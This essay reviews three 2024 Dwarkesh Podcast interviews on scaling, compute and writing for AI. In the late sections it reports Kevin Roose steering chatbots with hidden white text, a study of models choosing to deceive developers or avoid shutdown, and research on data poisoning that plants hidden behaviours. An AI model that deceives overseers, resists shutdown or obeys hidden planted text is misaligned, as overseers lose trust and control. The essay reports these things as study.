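# The Dwarkesh Podcast in autumn 2024: Gwern's first long interview and the compute buildout

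## The three episodes and how the Gwern interview was made

The Dwarkesh Podcast is an interview show on which Dwarkesh Patel talks at length with researchers, executives, historians and writers, often about artificial intelligence. In late 2024 he released three interviews that bear on where AI was heading. The chip analysts Dylan Patel and Jon Y appeared on 2 October, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen on 13 November, and the physicist Adam Brown on 26 December. The interviews total more than six hours. Much of that time goes to other subjects, but the guests also made claims specific enough to test about what makes a system intelligent, how much computing power companies would buy, and whether China could keep up in AI.

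The show had covered this subject all year. The earliest entry for 2024 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* is a narrated essay called "Will scaling work?", and later guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. The title of Schulman's episode mentions a plan for AGI in 2027. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though speakers define it differently. Around the three autumn interviews, Dwarkesh Patel published two written pieces on China and three notices for lectures by the historian Sarah Paine.

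Dylan Patel (not the host, Dwarkesh Patel) runs SemiAnalysis, a publication and research firm that covers AI hardware. Jon Y runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel on semiconductors and business history. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, Jon Y covers their face on camera to stay anonymous. Gwern writes long essays on gwern.net and was among the first people outside the AI companies to argue that language models would keep improving as they grew. Brown is a theoretical physicist at Stanford and leads BlueShift, a Google DeepMind team working on mathematics and reasoning.

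The chip interview runs 2 hours 10 minutes and Gwern's runs 1 hour 37 minutes, according to Apple's listing of Dwarkesh Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Brown's is the longest, at over two and a half hours, and has the least about AI. By the timestamps in Patel's *Adam Brown*, the chapter on AI lasts 23 minutes, and most of the rest is physics.

### Terms, and the state of AI in autumn 2024

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They write the totals in powers of ten, so a training run of 1e27 FLOP takes 10 to the power 27 operations. The common unit of supply in 2024 was the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs at most about 1e15 operations a second at the precision typically used in training. Analysts convert newer, faster chips into "H100 equivalents". A cluster is a set of chips connected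 so that they can train one model together.

The size of a training run is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 1e20 operations a second. If it achieves a plausible 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP. A run of 1e27 FLOP would take the same cluster about nine and a half months.

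Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries things and receives a reward when the result is good. A scaling law describes how prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers have measured such laws mostly in pretraining. In the simplest form, error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a small positive number, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−b). If b is 0.05, close to what OpenAI researchers measured for language models in 2020, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent.

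A scaling law does not determine which abilities a model will have at a given level of error. The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that general intelligence emerges when simple networks get enough compute and data. In the slang of the chip interview, a person or government is "scale-pilled" if they are convinced that more compute yields more capable AI and act on that belief.

Autumn 2024 fell between two generations of models. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was still the model that others were usually compared with, and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent "reasoning model", meaning a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Dylan Patel told the host that companies were training at sites with about 100,000 GPUs (the class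 of chip that includes the H100), or would be within six months.

Gwern's interview came out two months after o1, but the conversation took place before it.

### From a conversation to a video

The fullest account of the production comes from Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a page on gwern.net that reprints the conversation with notes. Gwern had met Dwarkesh Patel at a private conference and wanted to put their own small part in the story of scaling on the record. Gwern let Patel ask about anything on the condition that, for privacy, he publish only text and no audio or video of Gwern. They talked in person for several hours in August 2024, while Gwern was visiting the San Francisco Bay Area. Gwern and Patel then prepared a transcript, moving some of the questions around, cutting padding and adding links. Gwern was "a little shocked" that it came to more than 15,000 words.

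That would have satisfied the agreement, but Dwarkesh Patel wanted a video because hardly any of the show's viewers would read a transcript. Attempts with voice actors, computer-graphics services and synthetic voices failed. He eventually re-enacted the whole interview with a friend, Chris Painter, playing Gwern, because two people who knew each other would have better chemistry. He then replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. Gwern found the plan hilarious but was unsure it was a good one.

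Gwern reported that most viewers liked the result, although a fair number complained that the "AI voice" was robotic and unconvincing. Painter, who had actually provided the voice, responded to the complaints with a T-shirt reading "I AM NOT GWERN". The reception may have worsened since then. When clips circulated on Twitter again in mid-2026, most of the comments were extremely negative.

Dwarkesh Patel gives a shorter and slightly different account in *Gwern*, the episode's page on the show's site. He says he proposed meeting in person and using Painter's voice-over as a single plan, and Gwern was amused enough to agree. The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, but Gwern's is more specific, and a string of failed attempts would help explain why the episode came out three months after the conversation.

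The published interview consists of a written text and a performance of it. At the start of the episode, Dwarkesh Patel assures viewers that the words are Gwern's, though the face and voice are not. The words are Gwern's in roughly the sense that an essay's words are its author's, since Gwern worked on the text before it appeared. It is therefore fair to hold Gwern to the wording more strictly than one would hold a guest who was thinking aloud.

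Because the two rearranged some questions, the order of the answers is poor evidence of how one thought led to another, or of whether the host originally raised a challenge where it now appears. There is no public recording of the original conversation to check the cuts against. The cuts may have been large. At an ordinary speaking pace of 155 words a minute, 15,000 words take about 97 minutes, almost exactly the length of the episode, but the conversation lasted several hours. Some of the difference will be pauses and padding, but only the two participants know how much of it was argument.

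The other two transcripts have different weaknesses. Dwarkesh Patel left the chip interview close to live talk, and even kept the moment when Dylan Patel breaks off to take a call from Nvidia. The guests joke, interrupt each other and quote numbers from memory, so figures from that episode are best read with the latitude given to speech. For the Brown interview, Dwarkesh Patel used software to generate the transcript and language models to edit it. He warns readers of possible hallucinations and typos, so an odd phrase may not be Brown's. The timestamps also jump back to zero about six minutes in.

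The 2024 conversation was probably Gwern's first long interview, though the evidence is circumstantial. Gwern agreed to it partly to satisfy "persistent demands" that they go on a podcast, and people do not usually demand that of someone who already does. The *‘interview’ directory* on gwern.net lists it with three lists of questions for other people, all from 2025 and 2026. The writer Adam Mastroianni interviewed Gwern in November 2025, and *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* describes that interview as a follow-up to the conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. Gwern may still have had an earlier long exchange, by email for instance.

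### Three wordings of the same interview

The wording of a Gwern quotation depends on whether it comes from the transcript on the show's site, Gwern's own copy, or what Painter says in the episode.

Painter's wording is looser than the written text. In the podcast app Metacast's machine transcript of the audio for Dwarkesh Patel's *Gwern Branwen* (2024), phrases such as "I think" and "kind of" soften many sentences that are flat assertions in the text. Sometimes this changes a claim. In the text, Gwern asserts that the brain has no "IQ gland", no single spot where an injury would wipe out fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. Painter's version is closer to a prediction that this will turn out to be true. The written text came first, so the hedges are most likely Painter's, and they make Gwern sound more tentative than he does in writing. The written versions are therefore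 better to quote, and they also avoid transcription errors such as Metacast's rendering of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* as "Erdogan".

The show's transcript and the copy on gwern.net agree almost word for word, but Gwern has made a few small changes in the copy without marking them. In a passage about DeepMind's researchers getting rid of more and more of the "tree search" in a game-playing program, Gwern's copy has the name of the specific method, "Monte Carlo tree search". Another change affects an argument. In 2024 Gwern predicted that companies made up entirely of AIs would make "myopic choices" that fail in the long run, and would lose to companies under a human leader. Gwern's copy changes the phrase to "myopic 'justifiable' choices". This sharpens the idea by explaining why such a company might not notice its mistakes, since each decision would look defensible when the company made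 it.

The additions in square brackets are easier to spot. Dwarkesh Patel's transcript has three: a note that he laughs, a stray editorial "it", and a question for the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, which Gwern had not wanted to improvise and presumably supplied during editing. Gwern's copy has more than a dozen others. They are undated, but the page's introduction mentions events of mid-2026, so some may have been added nearly two years after the conversation.

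Many of them are harmless. Gwern gives the source of a remark by Wittgenstein, points to related essays, and advises writers not to bother with web design until they have 100,000 words to put on a site. Two very short ones touch on AI. One gives the invention of ResNets, a neural network design from 2015, as an example of discovery by trial and error. The other adds the slogan "reward is enough" to a sentence about the older approach of learning everything from rewards. The slogan refers to the thesis that reinforcement learning could in principle produce intelligence by itself.

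Three longer additions strengthen Gwern's case about scaling after the fact:

- To the claim that more intelligence is just more compute for the same kind of search, Gwern adds a comparison with graphics chips. A new chip trains far smarter networks than an old one, yet it knows no secret algorithm and merely multiplies faster. The old chip could run the finished network and get identical results, given time. Gwern introduces this as an example they would give "now".
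- To the claim that one can always extract from a large network a small one that does a specific task equally well, Gwern adds that the continual success of ever smaller language models should be less surprising. The claim itself belongs to 2024. The suggestion that later events bear it out does not, and it would be a mistake to credit the interview with a forecast about small models.
- To a passage about browsing old journals in university libraries, Gwern adds that reading papers from symbolic AI, the earlier tradition of hand-written rules, had taught them what an AI bubble looks like and how limited the older systems were. This is a further reason for having recognized scaling early, and it is missing from the history of their views that they gave Dwarkesh Patel.

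The most important addition for judging the interview concerns reinforcement learning. In August 2024 Gwern told Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems were poor at acting on their own because developers hardly trained them to act. Gwern said that "nobody wants to train agents in a proper reinforcement learning way" and that everyone wanted to rely on language models and use as little reinforcement learning as possible. In the bracketed addition, Gwern concedes that the labs have since begun "real RL training", but says the results still depend on powerful pretrained models because reinforcement learning is one of the most resource-intensive ways to learn anything. Someone who reads only gwern.net could take the passage for a single balanced view, but the 2024 remarks are much blunter. OpenAI previewed o1 within weeks of the conversation.

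## Does intelligence come from computing power? Gwern's argument and its tests

Gwern at first doubted the view they later became known for. In the mid-2000s they read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued that AI was more or less futile until computers matched the brain's processing power, and that researchers would then find a suitable neural network design. In Dwarkesh Patel's transcript, Gwern recalls thinking this was "magical thinking", because algorithms seemed to be difficult mathematics that buying a supercomputer would not produce. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same trend to make dated predictions in a series of blog posts. Gwern recalls him predicting a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025, and AGI by 2030.

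These were hardware forecasts, based on the assumption that the algorithm would be found once the machine existed. A scaling law is more modest and better supported, since it is only a measured curve of prediction error. Gwern thinks the most important paper of 2017 should have been one from the Chinese company Baidu, in which such curves continued more or less indefinitely.

The scaling hypothesis is a stronger claim than any scaling law, and it also differs from Moravec's argument. Moravec argued that somebody would need enough compute to find a good design, while the scaling hypothesis holds that a simple design will do. Gwern's own argument mostly supports Moravec's version.

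### Why compute would come before ideas

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Discoveries in deep learning come mostly from trial and error, with a good deal of luck. A small change to a setting or to the architecture can decide whether a network works at all.
2. Every trial costs compute. A researcher who can afford only a few will usually see them fail, and will drop an idea that was correct.
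3. Understanding comes afterwards. Once something works, researchers can simplify it and find out why.
4. Papers conceal this by telling a tidy story. A researcher who knows that their own result was lucky still assumes that the lab next door works by deep insight.
5. So compute comes before algorithms, and the field overrates algorithms because it believes its own papers.

Gwern's best example is the ResNet, a network in which signals can skip layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. Gwern says that researchers published the idea in 1988 and that it worked, but at too small a scale to be useful. It became a revolution only in 2015.

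The example shows that compute was necessary, but not that it was enough. The Microsoft researchers who introduced ResNets in 2015 also trained plain networks without the skip connections, and found that a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, even though it used more compute.

The ResNet story illustrates that an idea can be worthless below a certain scale. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, discusses such "scale-dependent" methods in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He gives a made-up case in which one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 1e25. With methods of this kind, there is no clean way to divide the credit between the idea and the hardware.

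Some direct evidence supports the second premise. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists difficulty running experiments among the handicaps of companies with little compute. But the strong form of the premise, that research can go no faster than the supply of chips allows, now looks wrong. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined research at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) concludes from this examination that extra labor from AI had roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow progress later.

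### GPT-3 as the decisive test

Gwern's belief in scaling grew gradually at first. Through the 2010s they noticed that datasets and models kept growing, that researchers moved from one graphics chip to two and then eight, and that the same networks kept proving useful for new things. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, amounted to an experiment because it had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, instead of 1.5 billion. Gwern reasoned that the results would automatically be much better if scaling worked and unimpressive if it didn't.

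A page or two into the GPT-3 paper, Gwern saw a chart of how well the model learned tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and concluded that "Legg and Moravec and Kurzweil were right". Other people on Twitter were complaining that GPT-3 did not even set records, and Gwern wrote the essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" largely out of annoyance.

It was a good test because little changed except the scale, and the result could have gone the other way. But one enormous run of a known design is little evidence for or against premises 1 to 4, which concern the many small experiments needed to find a design. A hundredfold increase in size also couldn't establish where the curve ends. Gwern credits the hardware forecasters with the result, but it bears mainly on the scaling hypothesis, for which it was strong evidence but not proof.

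### Search over Turing machines

When Dwarkesh Patel asked what a grand theory of intelligence would look like, Gwern said that all intelligence is "search over Turing machines". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. On this view, learning means trying more and longer programs and keeping those that work on particular problems. Gwern described intelligence as "a tremendous number of special cases", with no master algorithm underneath.

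Gwern uses the same idea to explain why intelligence is rare in nature. In a niche that never changes, evolution can encode the right small program in the genes, and an animal born knowing what to do will outcompete one that needs days to learn it.

Dwarkesh Patel was not convinced. He said his clever friends seem to have "more juice", a general horsepower that they can apply to anything, rather than a longer list of learned tricks, and that this sounds like a master algorithm. Gwern replied that the horsepower is real and that it is compute, which lets a cleverer person search more programs for longer.

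This accounts for the friends, but if the same search works on chess, French and plumbing, then the search procedure is itself general and starts to look much like the master algorithm whose existence Gwern denies. Adam Brown's experience at Google DeepMind also suggests something general. In Dwarkesh Patel's transcript of their conversation, Brown reports that making a model better at one thing generally makes it better at others. Gwern can answer that models recombine learned pieces, but a collection of special cases would not by itself lead anyone to expect improvements to carry over.

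The number of possible programs is also a problem for the theory. There are 2^100, or about 1.3e30, programs that are only 100 bits long, so a training run of 1e27 FLOP could not use even one operation on each. Real training follows gradients, making small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, so it never tries most of the possibilities. How well a method narrows the search depends on its algorithm. Because the theory leaves open how much searching each operation accomplishes, it can't show that compute is what matters.

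### The slowdown of late 2024

The interview came out during a week of reports that scaling was producing smaller gains. On 9 November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two days later Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the few people Gwern credits with seeing the trend early, thought results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November, the day the episode appeared, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. In December Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

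Sutskever's diagnosis is consistent with the scaling laws, which assume that data grows along with compute. But it implies that data is the scarce input, which is harder to reconcile with the slogan that compute comes first.

OpenAI's own figures later confirmed the reporters' account, at least for OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of how well its base models predict text they have not seen. He comes close to restating the scaling hypothesis when he describes the industry's many techniques as mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training one big predictor. The record uses log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came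 next. A lower score means better prediction.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart. Raschka maintains, from the same chart, that pretraining never plateaued and merely became boring. They may both be right, because the chart plots the models against dates and not, as Raschka complains, against training compute. A nearly flat stretch could mean that extra compute had stopped helping, or that OpenAI had not added much. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the plateau was specific to OpenAI and is not evidence against the scaling laws.

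Even so, the models improved a great deal in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continues into 2026, finds that frontier progress roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same change, delayed. If so, less of the speedup is left for Davidson's AI labor to explain.

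The interview has aged worst on reinforcement learning. Gwern called it "the cherry on the cake", a little extra training on top of a pretrained model, and said that hardly anyone was trying to use it properly. Raschka supports the later defense that the results still depend on pretrained models, since pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training makes usable. But the episode weakens the idea that one simple recipe would keep being enough, because somebody had to work out that additional compute was better used in a different way.

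### The acceleration of 2026

Then pretraining picked up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the yearly fall went from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent. On this fit, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

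Under a scaling law, progress should slow slightly, because each further reduction in error takes more compute than the last. For the curve to become seven times steeper, the logarithm of *effective* compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods and data) has to grow about seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year, which no amount of construction could deliver. But if OpenAI had been barely scaling, at 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be 1.5^7, or about 17-fold.

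The second case is close to gw's proposal that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and ran the result on chips it had been underusing. This seems the most likely explanation, mainly because it requires so few assumptions. It also means that one should not extend the steeper line very far, since the backlog will run out.

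The break may be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into fragments, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its test set, taken from its own code, is small. Broader capability indexes have not departed from their trends in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which releases Anthropic's own loss curve, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

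So the chart cannot show whether progress came from compute or algorithms. Better evidence comes from the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, who with Jerry Han trained small models on every combination of recipe and dataset from 2019 to 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data made compute 12 times as productive, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as productive. The debate over compute and algorithms tends to leave out data, the larger factor.

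The two gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the estimates of three- to fourfold a year collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The size of the experiment may explain part of the gap, since methods that depend on scale would have little effect in models this small. Gwern would probably welcome Patel and Han's own view that the main achievement of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big training runs from breaking down.

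The case of Magic, an AI company without the giant clusters of its rivals, fits the argument less well. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, or around half of what GPT-3 took. Magic went looking for better algorithms because it was short of chips. Gwern's premises allow for this, since half of GPT-3's compute is still enough for a great many small trials. But the conclusion that compute comes first needs softening, because past some minimum, a shortage of compute can also lead people to new ideas.

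### The 2028 date and the order of automation

Between 2005 and 2010, Gwern expected AGI well after 2050. From 2012, when a network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, Gwern's estimate moved about two years earlier every year. At that rate, an estimate of 2052 in 2012 would have moved to 2028 by 2024, and 2028 is the date Gwern gave Dwarkesh Patel.

They offered 2028 as "a good personal planning starting point", borrowed from Anthropic, and attached no probability to it. The reasoning was that a person who plans for 2028 and turns out to be wrong has lost little. The date shaped Gwern's choice of work for the same reason.

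As of late 2026, Gwern's forecast looks sensible and fairly likely to come true. In November, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65. By this Legg means a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, which is a lower bar than matching experts at everything. Legg's estimate is not independent support for Gwern's forecast, since Legg's extrapolations helped persuade Gwern.

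Gwern also predicted that AIs would replace workers from the bottom of companies upward, until a human chief executive with taste and a long view oversaw a pyramid of AIs, accepting some of their proposals and rejecting others. Companies would copy whole departments of AIs that worked well together, vary the copies at random and keep the best.

The lower half of this is happening much as described. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which still leaves most projects below the professional standard.

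The index doesn't test the upper half, because in a freelance project the client has already decided what is worth making. The pyramid does exist in places. For example, dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to produce Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026. It is unclear whether the human is at the top because of better judgment or only because nobody has tried removing them. Gwern argued that the human was needed because AIs are myopic, but that argument dates from before the labs took up serious reinforcement learning.

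### Brown's last step

Brown told Dwarkesh Patel that the last thing these systems manage might instead be to invent general relativity from the physics of around 1900. This might happen "perhaps in 10 years", and there would then be little left for humans to do. Brown thinks models in some sense interpolate between things they have seen, at ever higher levels of abstraction, and that at a high enough level even Einstein's step from Newton would count as interpolation.

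For some years Brown had given models the final exam from their graduate course on general relativity at Stanford. Three years before the interview the models scored zero. A year before, they did about as well as a weak student, and by late 2024 they got nearly everything right. Brown never published the exam, so the models are unlikely to have memorized it, although they had surely read the textbooks. Passing the exam was still far from doing research. Brown had not seen a model do even a toy version of inventing general relativity, and said that telling a model to quantize gravity got a physicist nowhere.

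Two years later, AI is producing first-rate research mathematics. The LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximation, in October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November. Brute search for counterexamples can't easily explain this progress, since by djbinder's count counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof contains a completely new construction.

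Brown's last step is a different kind of problem. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested setting a thousand copies of a model to think about oddities in physics for a year. Brown answered that this works best when a right answer is easy to recognize, as with a proof that a computer can check. A new physical theory can't be checked that way. Agreement with the data is not enough, since the first models with the Sun at the center fitted the planets' motions no better than the older ones with epicycles. Physicists have also relied on a sense of beauty, which Brown thinks somebody would have to teach AI models. OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined is a borderline case, but physicists had already supplied the theory and mathematicians had stated the problem.

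Demis Hassabis, who expects AGI within two to three years, has proposed a version of Brown's challenge as an actual test: train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. This is easier than Brown's version because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. But it is also harder in one way, because the world had far less text in 1911 than the internet holds now. Scaling depends on large amounts of data, so a system might fail the test for lack of data rather than lack of ability.

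## Writing for AI systems, and Gwern's career as an independent writer

Language models learn mostly from text that people have put online. Gwern therefore argues that people should write more and publish it where the companies that train models can collect it. Gwern made this case in a comment on the forum LessWrong, and the economist Tyler Cowen brought it to a wider audience in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). When Dwarkesh Patel brought up the comment, Gwern compared writing to voting "on the future of the Shoggoth". The Shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and people in AI use the name half-jokingly for the alien thing behind a chatbot's polite manner.

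The argument, which Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, develops beyond the interview, runs roughly like this:

1. Models learn from text, and they pick up values and habits from it as well as facts.
2. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has another way to influence them. Without a job at a leading lab or one of a handful of key roles, Gwern told Patel, a person's influence "rounds off to 0".
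3. A value that nobody has put into text does not exist as far as a model is concerned, and a future shaped by AI may have no place for it.
4. Early text may count for most. Once models train largely on material they generate themselves, the human writing they started from could already have set their direction.
5. So people who care what AI systems value should write now, even though publishing exposes them to identification and attack.

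Patel asked whether the point of writing for AI systems was to steer the models or to make sure that one's own persona survives in them. Gwern said both. Steering requires the text to change how a model behaves, but for a persona to survive, the text only has to last until some later system can read it, and an ordinary archive would be enough for that.

### What is still worth writing

Gwern also chooses projects with the expectation of AGI in mind, using 2028 as the planning date. A project qualifies if Gwern would enjoy it whatever an AI could do, if it covers only the human part of a job, such as explaining what one wants and why, or if it records something nobody has written down. Gwern tries to drop everything else, because it would be useful for two or three years at best before an AI could have done it.

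The human part is mostly preference. Gwern says "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". Only you can decide which kind you like, and anyone else's decision would be worthless because it would not be your preference.

But Gwern also expects later systems to recover any stable trait, the sort a person would keep even with amnesia, from that person's writing. Details a person could ordinarily forget would be lost, such as how they felt at a particular time or what they thought of a movie. A lasting taste in ice cream looks like a stable trait, so the slogan doesn't quite fit the theory. The theory implies that someone who has already published a great deal would preserve more by keeping a diary than by writing another essay about their values.

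### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

Gwern cited Kevin Roose as a cautionary example. In early 2023 Roose, then a *New York Times* columnist, published a long and disturbing conversation with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Within weeks Microsoft had changed the product so that users could no longer reach Sydney. Gwern told Patel that current models, "all of them, not just GPT-4", mistreat Roose because the conversation showed him to be a privacy-invading liar.

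Kevin Roose did document hostility from chatbots in *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, published in The New York Times on 30 August 2024. According to an excerpt on Longreads, readers sent him screenshots for months in which chatbots turned oddly hostile at his name. A version of Meta's Llama 3, which has no connection to Bing, ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose." But the screenshots are a skewed sample, since few readers would bother to send in a polite answer, and they don't establish that every model was hostile to him.

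The cause is uncertain too. Roose's theory is that models learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot and so "saw" him as a threat. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason has a more mundane explanation: a model produces the most plausible response, and many people online are rude about Roose. This seems more likely, because it doesn't assume that models side with Sydney. It also weakens Gwern's advice to write for the persona one would like to become, since other people would have written the text that did the damage.

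Roose then tried to repair his reputation by adding flattering text to his website, in white letters that human visitors couldn't see. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that chatbots began praising him within days, although he could not rule out coincidence. He also planted a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated it, but labeled it humorous. Companies do not train a new model in days, so the hidden text probably reached the chatbots through web search. This route is quicker than the one Gwern has in mind, but less durable, because it works only while the page can be found.

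Sydney left a clearer trace than Roose's quarrel did. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, collected 4,536 animal fables from 12 models made by five companies. A third were written with only the background instruction "You are Sydney". With that instruction, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote strings of near-identical phrases, as the original Sydney had, though the original strings were probably a by-product of faulty settings at Microsoft. The researchers offer this as an example, not a full analysis of style. When they gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet Bing's original instructions instead, it replied that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fable anyway, so a model can know a persona well without taking it on.

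### Experiments on training text

Since the interview, researchers have tested whether text about AI changes how models behave. The worry behind much of this work is "self-fulfilling misalignment", the possibility that models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AIs behaving badly.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments), varying only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. An AI wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety, including interviews from the Dwarkesh Podcast. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. With most discussion of AI removed,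 the rate was 31 per cent. When invented documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 per cent of the data, the rate fell to 9 per cent, while documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 per cent.

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model had barely any leaning, and 51 per cent is weak evidence that gloomy text makes models worse. The drop to 9 per cent is much more convincing. The rate also fell from 40 per cent to 6 on a separate set of questions for which the team had written no documents.

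The difference remained after the models were trained as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. So the training text clearly affects behaviour, but writers can't assume that a model will imitate what they describe. Tice and colleagues caution that their models are small, that two-way choices are a crude test, and that they didn't try the reinforcement learning now common at the leading labs.

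The problem for an individual writer is quantity. Five million published words come to perhaps 6.7 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 800 times as many, and commercial training sets are far larger than theirs.

A text's share of the training data may be the wrong measure of its influence, though. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate tampering with training data. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. This is good evidence that a small amount of text can affect a model even when it is a tiny share of the data. But this kind of tampering plants a narrow, hidden behavior that nothing else in the data contradicts. The finding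 may not apply to an essay on how people ought to live, because the data contains many other views on that subject.

A third experiment used about as much text as that imaginary author wrote. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took an existing model of 8 billion parameters and trained it further on some 3,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison is uneven because the question-and-answer model learned from only about 0.19 million tokens. The model trained on documents also became more compassionate toward humans, which the documents had not taught. That counts against the premise that unwritten values go unrepresented, because a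 model can extend a value to cases nobody wrote about. However, its advantage over the question-and-answer model disappeared after 5,000 further training examples unrelated to animals.

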